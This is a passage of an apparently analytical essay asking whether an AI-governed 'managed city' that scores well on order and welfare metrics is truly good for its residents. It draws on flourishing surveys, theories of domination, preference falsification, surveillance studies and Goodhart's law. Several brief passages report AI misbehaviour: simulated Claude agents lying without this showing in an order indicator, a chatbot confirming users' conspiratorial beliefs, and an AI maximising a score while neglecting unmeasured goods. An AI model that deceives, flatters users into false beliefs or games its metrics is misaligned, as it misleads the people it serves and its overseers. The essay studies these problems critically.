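Flourishing also differs from life evaluation, the rating on Cantril's ladder. *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing* reports a correlation of 0.75 between the two measures, using data from 162 countries between 2009 and 2019. But Indonesia ranked 10th for flourishing and 89th on the ladder, while Uzbekistan ranked 5th for flourishing and 59th on the ladder. Denmark ranked first on the ladder and 13th for flourishing.

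One explanation is that the picture of a ladder makes people think about money and status. In *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder*, Padgett, Felton and colleagues (2026) found that a question about life satisfaction correlated more strongly than the ladder with the other eleven flourishing questions in all 22 countries. But life satisfaction also correlated more strongly with the financial questions in 14 of those countries, which the researchers would not have expected if the ladder is mainly about money. Life satisfaction may have done better partly because it is one of the twelve questions in the index, so people answer it alongside the others. Its average correlation was still only 0.52 with meaning and 0.30 with character, so a single rating leaves out much of what the index covers.

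### How far to trust the index

VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues warn against treating the country averages as rankings, because translation, survey method and habits of answering differ between countries. The warning is well justified. With the financial questions left out, Australia came 19th of the 22 countries and Indonesia came first. In the 162-country study, which also left out money, Australia came 3rd, well ahead of Indonesia. The years differ, but the results more likely differ because the two studies asked different questions under similar headings.

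The answers are also self-reports, so adaptation can affect them as much as it affects happiness surveys. Indonesians were the most content of any country with their relationships, yet Indonesia ranked lower on having an intimate friend than on most other measures. Japan did badly on both measures. Harvard Gazette's *More proof that money isn't everything* (2025) reports that Japanese people were the least likely to say they had an intimate friend, although they are richer and live longer than Indonesians.

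None of the twelve questions is about freedom, choice or control. The wider survey includes questions about freedom and political voice, but the answers don't enter the index. Averaging also lets high scores in one domain offset low scores in another. Suppose residents of the managed city gave 9 for happiness, health and relationships, 10 for financial security, and 4 for meaning and character. Their average would be 7.5, just below Poland and above the United States, Sweden and Japan. The city would score well on an index designed to measure more than comfort, even though its residents reported that their lives had little purpose.

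### What VanderWeele and Teubner ask of AI

In *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, VanderWeele and Teubner (2026) apply the six domains to AI products. They sort the products into those that are helpful or harmless (search, travel planning, robotic surgery), those that are probably harmful, and those that help up to a point, such as a tutor that a student comes to depend on. They want chatbots to remind users that they are not talking to a human and to suggest time with other people. They also suggest that employers could require staff to show they can do a task unaided before using AI to help with it. Their most controversial proposal is that companies should consider ending all relational chatbots, which people use as friends or partners.

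They think people can't "outsource" reasoning, creativity, relationships, meaning or joy without giving up on a good life. Their paper concerns individual users and largely sets government aside, but this claim is directly relevant to the managed city. Someone who asks a program to write a poem gets a poem, perhaps a better one than she could have written, but she hasn't written one. Likewise, residents whose systems govern well get good government but don't do the governing themselves.

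VanderWeele and Teubner also argue for caution on the grounds that the benefits of AI are mostly instrumental while its threats are intrinsic. That contrast is doubtful. Robotic surgery is a means to health, which their own index treats as an end in itself, but a companion chatbot that crowds out friends also does harm through its effect on something else that matters. The claim about outsourcing is better because it concerns goods that consist in a person's own activity.

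Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) say in *Optimising for Flourishing* that little research estimates the causal effect of chatbot use on flourishing, and that one randomised trial of different chatbots had no group that didn't use one. In another trial, three weeks with a more flattering chatbot left people less satisfied with meeting others in person. That result is a reason for concern about flattery but a rather weak basis for ending a whole class of products. Commercial interests may also matter, since VanderWeele reports consulting fees from Gloo, a technology company, and Teubner co-founded another, Filter Labs.

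Ruan and colleagues go further, proposing flourishing as a main test of whether AI succeeds. They recommend safeguards so that gains in one domain can't conceal serious losses in another. These would flag the city's score of 4 for meaning. They say their measure isn't ready to serve as a reward function, the score an AI system learns to maximise, and that the public must help specify it. They include agency in their description of flourishing, but their six domains are physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary, so a system could do well on all six while making every decision itself.

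### Who writes the list?

Critics can call any list of goods paternalistic. Aristotle thought that some people were slaves by nature and that women's reason lacked authority, so his account of the good life left out most of the people he knew. A modern list may have similar faults that its writers can't see. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* reports Alison Jaggar's criticism that Nussbaum pays too little attention to unequal power, which affects whose view of a good life gets heard.

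Sen leaves the choice of capabilities to public discussion. Nussbaum presents her list as open to revision and hopes that people with different religions and philosophies can accept it. Researchers can also ask people what they value. *Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) describes new questions in the Global Flourishing Study about how much people value each domain. The answers could show whether the six domains reflect what respondents care about, though only 38% of the Indonesian sample returned for the second annual survey.

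None of these replies fully answers a further objection, put by the philosopher Peter Railton. It is hard to believe that something can be good for a person who would find nothing attractive in it, even if she were fully informed and thinking clearly. If a resident tries sitting on a school board, understands it perfectly well and hates it, it seems perverse to say that her life is going better. A supporter can accept this and say that agency improves a life only when the person comes to value it. But then agency does nothing for the welfare of residents who would never value it.

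If the AI systems in the managed city write the list, they make one more important decision on the residents' behalf. But if the residents write it and the systems have to follow it, the residents are already governing themselves to some extent.

### The verdict on the managed city

On this view, the residents are well off in some respects and badly off in others. They have health, safety and company, which clearly make their lives much better than life in a famine. But they don't plan their own lives, choose their work or help run their city, so they are worse off than equally safe people who do. Their contentment counts in the city's favour, but less than it does on the second position, because they have never had the chance to want anything else.

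People who hold this position disagree about how large the loss is. An Aristotelian will probably think it enormous. Someone with a longer list of goods may think it moderate, especially if residents have absorbing friendships and make music. Nussbaum would say that the city fails on two of her ten capabilities, whatever it achieves on the other eight.

Suppose, as before, that giving residents back their votes and their choice of work would lower average life satisfaction from 8 to 7.8. Most supporters of this position would still say that the residents' lives had improved. If the average fell to 5 and burglary came back, many of them would hesitate. Aristotle, Sen and Nussbaum don't specify how much crime would outweigh a given gain in political participation.

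## The fourth position: freedom and self-rule matter even where welfare does not suffer

Supporters of the fourth position don't have to settle that trade-off, because they don't claim that self-rule would make the residents better off. They think a society can do well on every measure of welfare and still wrong its members. Suppose an election clerk throws away a man's ballot. His candidate wins anyway and he never finds out, so his life goes just as it would have gone had the ballot been counted. Most people would still say the clerk wronged him, and supporters of the fourth position make the same complaint on behalf of a whole population.

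### Living by another's leave

The best-known argument for this view concerns a servant with a kindly master. The philosopher Philip Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces the idea behind it to the Roman republic. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To interfere with someone's choice is to remove an option, replace it (by attaching a penalty, for example), mislead her about it, or credibly threaten to do one of these things.
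2. The kindly master does none of this to his servant.
3. So if freedom is only the absence of interference, the servant is free.
4. But the servant does as he likes only because the master is willing, and nothing would stop the master if he changed his mind.
5. Someone who can act only by another's leave isn't free, even if the other person always gives it.
6. So freedom requires that nobody has an unchecked power to interfere.

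Pettit's name for living under such a power is domination. His other standard case is Nora, the wife in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. As Prospect retells it, her husband Torvald has tremendous power over her but denies her nothing. (In the play he forbids her macaroons, but the argument works better without them.)

Pettit is concerned mainly with such power over the basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house and managing one's own affairs. In his view, people have enough protection when they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Because this test depends on whether people have good reason for fear, not whether they feel it, a woman can live under domination without knowing it or minding, and a survey of her feelings would not reveal it.

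Critics mostly attack step 5. Lazar's *Lecture I* (2024) defines liberty as protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it. Lazar thinks that removing even the mere possibility of interference is neither achievable nor desirable. On that definition, a servant whose master is almost certain to stay kind has lost very little liberty. Pettit replies by distinguishing the possibility that someone might gain power over you, which should worry you only to the extent that it is likely, from the fact that someone has that power now.

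If only risk counted, this servant would be freer than a free man in a rough district who has a 5% chance of being assaulted this year. That is hard to believe. The servant seems to lack something besides safety. Pettit would call it freedom. Lazar could call it equality, which he treats as a separate value, so he can object to the master too.

### An AI manager that could interfere and doesn't

In a gentler version of the managed city, residents would choose their own jobs and homes. The systems could overrule any of these choices but never would have done so. On Pettit's argument, these residents would be in Nora's position. Residents of the managed city itself are even less free, because the systems already decide where they live and work.

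Every government taxes people and enforces laws, so interference alone doesn't make a government dominating. Pettit thinks that to avoid domination, citizens have to control three of the government's powers: to keep people inside the borders, to treat similar cases differently, and to choose which laws everyone must follow. The description of the city doesn't settle whether residents may leave. Software might do well on the second power by applying the same rules to everyone. The city fails completely on the third, because residents have no elections, courts or protests to change the rules through.

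Pettit also proposes a "tough-luck test". Suppose the authorities decide to build a prison behind a woman's house. Under the test, she should have good reason to think this was bad luck under a fair system, and not necessarily a sign that the authorities were hostile or indifferent to her. A resident of the managed city might trust the systems because of their record, but Pettit wants her assurance to come from a system of control in which she has an equal share.

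The city also has some merit under his theory. Muggers, violent husbands and bullying employers can all dominate people, and a city without crime or want has removed much of their power, though it has done so by giving its managers far greater power.

### Does a dominator need a will?

Software, unlike a kindly master, may have no will. Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue in *Rule by Automation* that automated systems can therefore reduce domination. Their example is a police officer who may search anyone he reasonably suspects. The standard is vague, so even in a democracy the decision to search depends partly on him. A program has no moods and no desire for deference.

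Sparks and Jayaram attach conditions, however. If customers can't challenge the decisions of a bank's lending program, and citizens have no influence over the bankers, the program merely carries out the bankers' will. They say an automated government should answer to the people's representatives, let citizens contest its decisions, and use only reasons that everyone can accept. The managed city doesn't meet the first two conditions. Their argument also excludes highly advanced AI with "something equivalent to a will", and running a city may require such AI.

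Pettit's fairly undemanding definition of an agent is a system that reliably brings about a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of the world. Some agents have a ready plan for each of a few situations, like lifeguards on a beach, while others make new plans as events require. Pettit's examples are people and groups, but a system that decides policing, housing and health care for a city would have to make new plans constantly, so it would seem to qualify. Pettit adds that a dominator must be aware of its power. People disagree about whether software can be aware of anything, but a system that plans for a city would at least need to represent what it can do.

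People may also control the software. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) argues that the algorithms behind social media and advertising already give companies unaccountable power over their users. If people in a company or committee could quietly change the city's goals, they would dominate the residents whether or not the software has a will.

Other philosophers define the wrong differently. Niko Kolodny objects to one person being inferior to another, and he thinks only human beings can be superior in this sense. On his view, if no human controls the systems, the residents may all be equals, though equally powerless. Sparks and Jayaram report that Dorothea Gädeke thinks domination can exist without a dominator, when laws and norms systematically disempower people. On her view, even a mindless system might dominate residents if its rules exclude them from every decision.

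The hardest case for Pettit is a city that runs on a rulebook that nobody can alter and that was written by people long dead. The city has no master, but its residents could still complain that they can't change the rules they live under. Lazar would describe this as a lack of collective self-determination.

Removing human discretion also has a drawback. People can resent an unfair judge, and the judge can feel ashamed. Sparks and Jayaram suggest that this mutual vulnerability may be part of a democratic community. If the systems send a boy to the wrong school, his mother can criticise the decision, but she has nobody to be angry with.

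### Mild despotism

The French aristocrat Alexis de Tocqueville described something like the managed city in the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840). He feared a new kind of despotism, "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". It would provide for people's security, manage their main concerns and keep them amused. He compared it to a parent who wants to keep the children from growing up.

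Tocqueville thought citizens could live in this kind of dependence under an elected government, leaving it briefly to choose their masters and then returning to it. So an election every few years wouldn't have satisfied him if officials decided everything in between.

Tocqueville isn't a pure example of the fourth position, because he also thinks people under mild despotism gradually lose the ability to think and act for themselves. A supporter of the third position would count that as a loss of welfare. Pettit's complaint would apply from the first day, before anyone had lost any of that ability.

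### The priority of liberty

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls argues that everyone is entitled to the same basic liberties, including the right to vote, freedom of speech and freedom of conscience. He puts these liberties before economic gains, writing that "liberty can be restricted only for the sake of liberty". By this rule, a society with equal liberties is more just than one without them, however rich the second is.

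He defends this by asking what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own class, talents, religion or aims. Someone who might turn out to belong to a persecuted faith wouldn't give up freedom of conscience for a higher income. The rule applies only once a society is well enough off for people to exercise these liberties. A starving country may have to wait, but the managed city is already well enough off.

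The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued against Rawls in 1973 that some people might sensibly give up political rights they hardly use if an authoritarian government would make them much richer. The managed city offers a similar bargain. Rawls later replied that people need the basic liberties to develop a sense of justice and to form and revise their own idea of a good life. This reply is plausible for freedom of conscience and speech but weaker for the vote, since many people revise their ideas of a good life without voting.

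The city's defenders could also appeal to the rule. Rawls counts freedom from assault as a basic liberty, so they could argue that the city restricts political liberty to protect people from violence. They would have to show that no arrangement with more self-rule could protect people equally well.

### Peace without justice

In April 1963 police in Birmingham, Alabama, arrested Martin Luther King Jr. for leading a march against racial segregation. Eight white clergymen had called the demonstrations unwise and untimely. In his "Letter from Birmingham Jail", King replies that white moderates prefer a negative peace, "the absence of tension", to a positive peace, "the presence of justice". He argues that the protesters brought existing tension into the open rather than creating it.

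An index that counts violent demonstrations would probably have rated Birmingham more peaceful before the campaign than during it, though segregation was equally unjust in both periods.

Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist, made a similar distinction central to peace research. In a 1969 article he defines negative peace as the absence of personal violence, such as assault and war, and positive peace as the absence of structural violence. He uses "structural violence" for harm that comes from how a society distributes resources and power, and that keeps people below what they could otherwise achieve. A death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century was probably unavoidable, but if someone dies of it today because she can't get the medicine that others have, Galtung calls that violence even if nobody meant to hurt her.

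Both men wrote about people who were suffering, so neither shows that a society can wrong people who are well off. The managed city passes Galtung's test on medicine and food but does badly on power, which he thinks is unequally distributed under structural violence. If the objection is that residents achieve less than they could, though, it is a complaint about flourishing.

### The case for good rulers

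In *Against Autonomy* (2013), the American philosopher Sarah Conly defends coercing people for their own good, because they predictably make mistakes about how to reach their own goals. A smoker wants a long life but underestimates the danger to himself, so banning cigarettes helps him get what he wants. She thinks such laws must serve people's own long-term aims, work, do more good than harm, and impose the smallest burden available. Since most people already accept seat-belt laws, it is hard to say why they should reject all laws of this kind.

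Conly wants to correct people's choice of means and leave their ends alone. The managed city's systems decide what schools should teach and which work people should do, and these decisions partly determine what residents come to want. Her argument could justify many of the city's safety rules, but not its whole system of government.

Daniel Bell, a Canadian political theorist, defends political meritocracy in *The China Model* (2015). He argues that voters are often ill-informed and neglect people who can't vote, such as future generations. He would keep elections for local government, where people understand the issues, and choose national leaders by examination and by their record in lower posts. Bell admits that such leaders may become corrupt or complacent, and may struggle to persuade people of their right to rule. An AI system might avoid bribery, but it would have even more trouble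 persuading people that it had a right to rule. Bell's argument also wouldn't justify replacing local elections with AI rule.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argues more generally that authority is normally justified when people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. If a patient would choose the right dose of a drug 60% of the time and her pharmacist 95% of the time, she has good reason to defer. The pharmacist is serving her aims and needn't be wiser about life in general.

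If the systems are better judges, Raz's account gives them a good deal of authority over medicine and traffic. But that authority must be justified separately for each subject, and Raz later adds that on some matters it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly. Marriage is an obvious candidate, and the two sides disagree, roughly, about whether voting is another.

Lazar raises another difficulty by imagining a virtual city, Pre-Emptopolis, where software makes wrongdoing impossible. Anyone who tries to hit a neighbour fails. A duty to obey makes no sense where nobody can disobey, but we can still ask who gave the designers the right to decide what is possible. Lazar thinks good results and fair procedures aren't enough to justify power, because the people subject to it must also have authorised it. Being correct about every dose would not by itself give Raz's pharmacist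 the right to lock the medicine cabinet.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepts that a friendly superintelligent AI would dominate people but doubts that this would be so bad. He imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten it. An AI that could never act against humanity's interests would let the attacks happen, while one that dominated humanity could prevent them. Luck concludes that we should want as much freedom as we can have while someone can still stop us for the right reasons. He also compares the AI to parents, who dominate their children and arguably should.

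The alien example shows that preventing an atrocity can matter more than freedom, but it gives no reason to let the same AI decide where people live when they threaten nobody. The comparison with parents is weaker still, as Luck partly concedes, because children lack abilities that adults have. He isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of dominator, and if it weren't, residents with no way to remove it would have to keep living under it.

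### Is this still about welfare?

When asked whether the managed city's calm amounts to welfare, supporters of the fourth position mostly change the subject, and they should admit it. "The city is deficient" can mean that life there is bad for the residents or that the city treats them unjustly, and either can be true without the other. A woman with an incurable illness may be badly off though nobody has wronged her. The man whose ballot was discarded has been wronged, but he may be no worse off.

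It often helps to ask what would fix the problem. If Torvald doubles Nora's allowance, her life may improve, but he still has as much power over her as before. A change in the law could end that power even if her allowance fell.

The two questions overlap. Pettit chooses the basic liberties partly because they are important for flourishing. Domination can also make people anxious and servile, which is bad for them on almost any theory of welfare. And someone with an objective list of goods could add non-domination to it, which would make the residents worse off by definition. But she would then have to explain why an unused power that nobody notices makes a life go worse, which is harder to defend than the claim that such a power is unjust.

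### The verdict on the managed city

On this view, the city wrongs its residents even if they are as well off as people can be. They can't contest the rules, choose who makes them or remove the systems that enforce them. Their contentment doesn't excuse this, just as Nora's wouldn't excuse the law that put her in Torvald's power.

If giving back votes and the choice of work lowered average life satisfaction from 8 to 7.8, Rawls would still require it, and wouldn't need to claim that anyone's life had improved. If restoring these freedoms also brought back violent crime, the decision would be harder, because assault violates basic liberties too. Pettit would have to weigh the power criminals have over people against the power the systems have over them, and neither philosopher gives an exact rule for making such trade-offs.

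The verdict is also unusually sensitive to a change that might not affect any measure of welfare. If residents who understood the alternatives held a binding vote each year on whether to keep the systems, most of the case against the city would disappear, even if their homes, health and moods stayed the same.

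## Does the absence of visible suffering show that people are well?

The managed city's residents say they are content, but they may not mean it, and supporters of all four positions need to know whether they do. A city that shows no suffering may have none, or it may have suffering that people don't notice, don't mention or can't get anyone to record. Its order metrics would look the same in either case.

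### From suffering to statistic

Before a wrong can affect an index, the victim has to feel it as a wrong and tell someone. An official or a researcher then has to record it, and whoever compiles the index has to count it. Some cases drop out at every step:

count = wrongs × share felt × share voiced × share recorded × share counted

Suppose a housing office treats 10,000 people unfairly in a year. If 80% of them realise it, half of those complain, clerks record 80% of the complaints and statisticians count 90% of the records, the published figure is 2,880. The next year the office treats 15,000 people unfairly, but complaining has become riskier, and only a quarter of those who realise it complain. If the other rates stay the same, the published figure falls by 25% to 2,160, which looks like an improvement even though unfair treatment has risen by half.

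In the Emergence AI simulation, the Claude agents' lies dropped out at the counting step, because the public order indicator didn't include lies.

### Harm that people rate highly

Losses can disappear at the first step if people have adapted to having little, or if the harm is a false belief, which feels the same as a true one.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm of this kind in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They searched for what they call "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their own values. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' suspicions that relatives and intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. In others, users asked Claude to write romantic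 messages word for word and to tell them how many hours to wait before sending them.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But that would be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations.

Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. Where there were signs that harm had actually occurred, users who had acted against their values or accepted a judgement that wasn't their own gave a thumbs up far less often than average. Users who had come to believe something false still gave a thumbs up more often than average, and most of them showed no regret.

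So the ratings revealed harm only when people recognised it. Part of that result comes from the method, because the team used regret as one sign of harmful actions, and people who regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly. The high ratings for conversations involving false beliefs are more informative, because the method didn't guarantee them.

The result still calls for caution because people who press a rating button may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Another Claude model did the classifying. Its labels fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Sharma and McCain also work for Anthropic, though the result is unflattering to the company.

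### Views that people keep to themselves

People who know that something is wrong may still say that all is well. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for this. It is hard to measure because people who do it have a reason to lie to researchers too.

Political scientists try to avoid this problem with list experiments, which let people answer a sensitive question without revealing their individual views. They divide respondents at random into two groups. One group sees three harmless statements, such as "I consider myself a sports fan", and each person reports only how many she agrees with. The other group sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the leadership". If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.2, about 70% of people agree with the sensitive statement. Researchers can't tell whether a particular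 person in the second group agrees with it, unless she agrees with all four statements or none.

Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, ran four of these experiments in a web survey in China and found self-censorship of 16 to 22 percentage points on common questions about support for the government. *Making the List* also found that Chinese respondents overstate their trust in government. It cites the published 2019 version of Robinson and Tannenberg's study as reporting that the share of people who lacked confidence in the central government was 25 percentage points higher than the share who admitted it when asked directly.

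Robinson and Tannenberg's respondents were younger, richer and more urban than the country as a whole. In June and November 2020, other political scientists surveyed about 2,000 people each time, using quotas to match the Chinese census on age, gender, income and province. The gaps were larger:

| | Direct question | List experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Supports Xi Jinping's leadership | about 95% | 65–70% |
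| Thinks the government works for the people | 90–94% | about 65% |
| Thinks China's system of government is best | 85–89% | just over 50% |

In the June survey, 64% of people said they wouldn't join a protest, and only 8% of those gave fear as the reason. In the list experiments, nearly 40% of respondents indicated that fear would keep them away.

The most worrying result is that ethnic minorities were more likely than the Han majority to say they supported Xi when asked directly, but their support was about 20 points lower than that of the Han in the list experiments. The state represses minorities more heavily, so the people with the most to fear appeared to be the most satisfied. An official who used the direct answers to find the unhappiest group would have picked the wrong one.

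### How far the Chinese results carry over

Fear distorts some surveys in authoritarian countries less than this. In Russia, a list experiment put support for Vladimir Putin at about 80%, compared with 87% when researchers asked directly. Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor pooled 21 studies and found that people overstate their support for authoritarian regimes by an average of 14 points.

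*In Search of Self-Censorship* (2021) gives a stronger reason for doubt. It examines how often people skip questions about their government, on the theory that frightened people would rather not answer. In many authoritarian countries, people skip them no more often than in democracies. That is some evidence against widespread pretence, but a frightened person might choose "strongly agree" for fear that skipping the question would look suspicious. The study also found more self-censorship in countries where nobody can compete for the top office in elections, and the managed city has no elections.

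A larger difficulty is that people who hide their opposition to the Communist Party can still be happy with their lives, and its supporters can be miserable. The survey questions were about politics, so the results don't show how many people in China lie about being happy.

In the managed city, the same systems assign a resident's flat, her job and her doctor, so if she says she is unhappy, she is also criticising the management. The systems have never been cruel, but she may stay quiet rather than find out how they treat people who complain.

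The pressure can also come from neighbours. *Reputational Self-Censorship* studies whether people on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, withhold their real views to avoid the disapproval of fellow citizens. In a city where everyone claims to be content, a resident who isn't may conclude that something is wrong with her.

Kuran used this kind of interdependence to explain why revolutions surprise nearly everyone. Suppose ten residents of a city all privately want change. Two of them will complain if one other person has, a third if two others have, a fourth if three have, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. Nobody wants to go first, so the city receives no complaints. If one of the first two loses patience and complains anyway, the other joins her, then the third, and soon all ten have complained, although nobody's opinion of the city has changed.

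### Preventing protest with facial recognition

A government can also make it harder for people to act on their grievances. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied whether facial recognition does this in China, combining government purchasing records with news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020.

Simply comparing places with more and less facial recognition would be misleading, because police buy more of it after unrest. But when there is unrest somewhere in China, local weather such as thunder and rain affects whether it also breaks out in a particular place. The researchers therefore tested whether weather that usually goes with unrest had a smaller effect where police had already bought more facial recognition.

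An increase of one standard deviation in facial recognition reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and by at least half where police had also bought high-resolution cameras. The first estimate is imprecise and, without an adjustment for population, only weakly significant. But AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that the result only reflects well-run places having less unrest.

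Beraja and colleagues didn't measure grievances, but cameras seem unlikely to settle disputes over land or wages. More likely, people with the same complaints stayed at home. Only about a quarter of the episodes were protests. The rest were threats, such as to boycott, and demands, which could include requests for material aid. The technology may therefore have suppressed some requests for help.

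Police forces also hired fewer officers in the year after they bought the technology. With more calm and fewer new police, these places would have scored better on measures of both order and administrative efficiency.

The study's unrest data come from news reports, so if officials who bought facial recognition also hid unrest from reporters, the technology would look more effective than it was. This explanation is less likely because the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which are probably censored to different degrees. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

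### Complaints that never reach the file

Even when someone complains, the complaint may not reach the statistics, especially if recording it would make the person who receives it look bad.

China has a petition system that lets people take grievances about local officials to higher authorities, if necessary in Beijing. For years, superiors judged local officials by the number of petitioners who came from their area. Under the "one-vote veto" rule, a serious failure on social stability could cancel out good results on everything else and deny an official a promotion. Officials could lower the number by resolving grievances, but many found it quicker to stop petitioners before they reached the reception office and were counted. In 2009 Human Rights Watch documented how local governments sent people to seize petitioners in Beijing and hold them in unofficial "black jails".

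The target also gave petitioners some power. In *Riots and Cover-Ups* (2009), the legal scholar Carl Minzner argues that it encouraged people to organise large, disruptive petitions, because these hurt officials most. The target was meant to produce calm, but it rewarded both cover-ups and disorder. In 2013 the central government stopped ranking provinces by the number of petitions.

Democracies have milder versions of the same problem. In 2014 the police inspectorate for England and Wales estimated that forces were failing to record about 19% of the crimes reported to them, and about a quarter of reported sexual offences. Police statistics therefore left out many victims who had come forward.

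### The long-term cost of a quiet country

East Germany was fairly calm for much of the 1960s and 1970s, and far fewer people left than before. Between 1949 and 1961 about 2.7 million people left, around a fifth of the population. From 1962 to 1988 only about 0.1% of the population left each year. Emigration fell because the government had built the Berlin Wall and ordered its soldiers to shoot people who tried to cross, so the drop is not evidence that life had become much better.

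The Stasi, the East German secret police, also kept the country quiet through a network of informers. By the 1980s about 1% of the population was secretly reporting on friends, neighbours and colleagues. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) estimates how this surveillance affected people after East Germany ceased to exist.

Places with many informers might have differed from other places anyway, so the researchers compared neighbouring counties on either side of district borders. The Stasi's district offices decided how intensively to spy, whereas East Berlin set nearly all other policy. The neighbouring counties therefore had similar schools, wages and laws, but could have quite different numbers of informers. The districts ceased to exist after reunification, which makes it easier to attribute later differences to the spying.

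In the 2019 version of the paper, Lichter and colleagues report that one standard deviation more informers, an increase of more than a third over the average, lowered trust in strangers after reunification by 0.1 standard deviations. It also lowered monthly income by €84 and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. People were less interested in politics and less likely to say they would vote. The effect on trust is small for any one person, but it lasted well beyond the state that caused it, and no measure of public order in 1985 would have included it.

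This result may not apply fully to surveillance by software. East Germans had good reason to distrust their friends because they had learned that a friend could be an informer. Surveillance by camera doesn't give people that reason, so residents of the managed city might go on trusting each other while they learned to distrust the systems. However, software could watch everyone, while the Stasi had to choose whom to watch.

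### Goodhart's law

The petition counts are an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, made the observation in 1975 about monetary policy. A central bank may notice that the money supply moves with inflation and try to control inflation by controlling the money supply. Banks and their customers then find other ways to lend and pay, and the money supply no longer tracks inflation as closely.

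Suppose it costs a housing office $1,000 to resolve a grievance and $100 to discourage someone from reporting it, perhaps with a longer form and an unhelpful clerk. If nobody judges the office by complaints, it has little reason to spend money on discouraging them, so complaints roughly follow grievances. If its superiors then order it to halve complaints, it can do so for a tenth of the cost by discouraging reports instead of resolving grievances. Complaints followed grievances before the order because the office had little reason to suppress them, so the relationship may not hold afterward.

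The link between order and prosperity in existing countries could break down in the same way if AI systems tried to maximise order scores.

AI developers face the same problem with user ratings. Companies have often trained chatbots with a preference model, a program that learns which replies people like and scores new replies accordingly. If people like some harmful replies, training could make those replies more common. Sharma and colleagues tested this by generating 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite harm and using one of Anthropic's preference models to choose among them. Choosing from more replies barely changed the rate of harmful ones, so the preference model didn't protect users, though it also didn't make the problem worse, as raw user ratings might have done.

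### Rewarding only what can be measured

A reward can also do damage even when nobody cheats and the measure is perfectly accurate. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed this in a 1991 paper on jobs that include several tasks. For example, a teacher can prepare pupils for a test or encourage their curiosity, but a school can measure only the test scores.

Suppose a district officer works eight hours a day. She spends *t*₁ hours keeping the streets quiet, which her superiors can measure, and *t*₂ hours helping residents with problems they would never report, which nobody can measure. Each task has diminishing returns, so the residents' benefit is

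*B* = √*t*₁ + √*t*₂

1. On a flat salary, she has no financial reason to prefer either task. If her superiors ask her to divide her time equally, she may as well do so. Each task then produces √4 = 2, for a total benefit of 4.
2. Her superiors now add a bonus for quiet streets. Every hour she moves to that task raises her pay, and every hour she spends on the other earns nothing.
3. If she responds only to pay, she spends all eight hours on quiet streets. That task now produces √8, or about 2.83, and the other produces nothing.

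The order metric has risen by 41%, but the residents' total benefit has fallen by 29%. The streets are quieter, and an auditor would find no errors in the figures.

Holmström and Milgrom's model is more general, because the officer also chooses how hard to work. Let *b*₁ and *b*₂ be what an extra hour on each task adds to her pay, and let *C*′ be what an extra hour of work costs her in tiredness and lost leisure. If the two tasks are equally tiring, she will do both only if

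*b*₁ = *b*₂ = *C*′

If nobody can measure the second task, *b*₂ is zero, and any positive *b*₁ draws her away from that task. A flat salary can therefore be better than a bonus, even if her superiors can measure the first task perfectly, as long as she will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Another solution is to give the two tasks to different people, so that a bonus for one task can't take time from the other.

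Real officers often care about their work, so few would abandon the second task completely. An AI system may lack that safeguard. If its developers train it to maximise a score, the score takes the place of the bonus, and the system has no reason to help residents in ways that don't affect the score unless its training has given it one.

### Some order metrics are hard to fake

A defender of order metrics can reply that these examples are mostly about complaints and protests, which are the easiest things to suppress. Homicide is harder to hide. The victim doesn't have to notice a wrong or report it, so homicides aren't lost at the first two steps, where other cases disappear. There is usually a body, a doctor has to certify the death, and a family asks questions. Health authorities also register deaths separately from the police, so anyone can compare the two counts.

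El Salvador shows how strong this reply is. By the official count, its homicide rate fell from over 100 per 100,000 people in 2015 to about 2 in 2024. Critics object that the count omits people killed by police and some bodies found in hidden graves. But even if the true rate in 2024 was five times the official one, the rate still fell by about 90%. In a country of six million, that means thousands fewer people are killed each year. Dismissing the figure because the government boasts about it means not taking those lives seriously.

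The homicide rate still doesn't include what the government did to lower it. Since March 2022, police and soldiers have arrested more than 80,000 people under emergency powers. Human rights groups say many were arrested without evidence of gang membership. An innocent man in an overcrowded cell may suffer terribly without adding to the homicide rate. So a fall in homicide is good evidence that fewer people are being murdered, which is a large gain on any theory of welfare, but poor evidence that people in general are well.

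### What makes an order metric trustworthy

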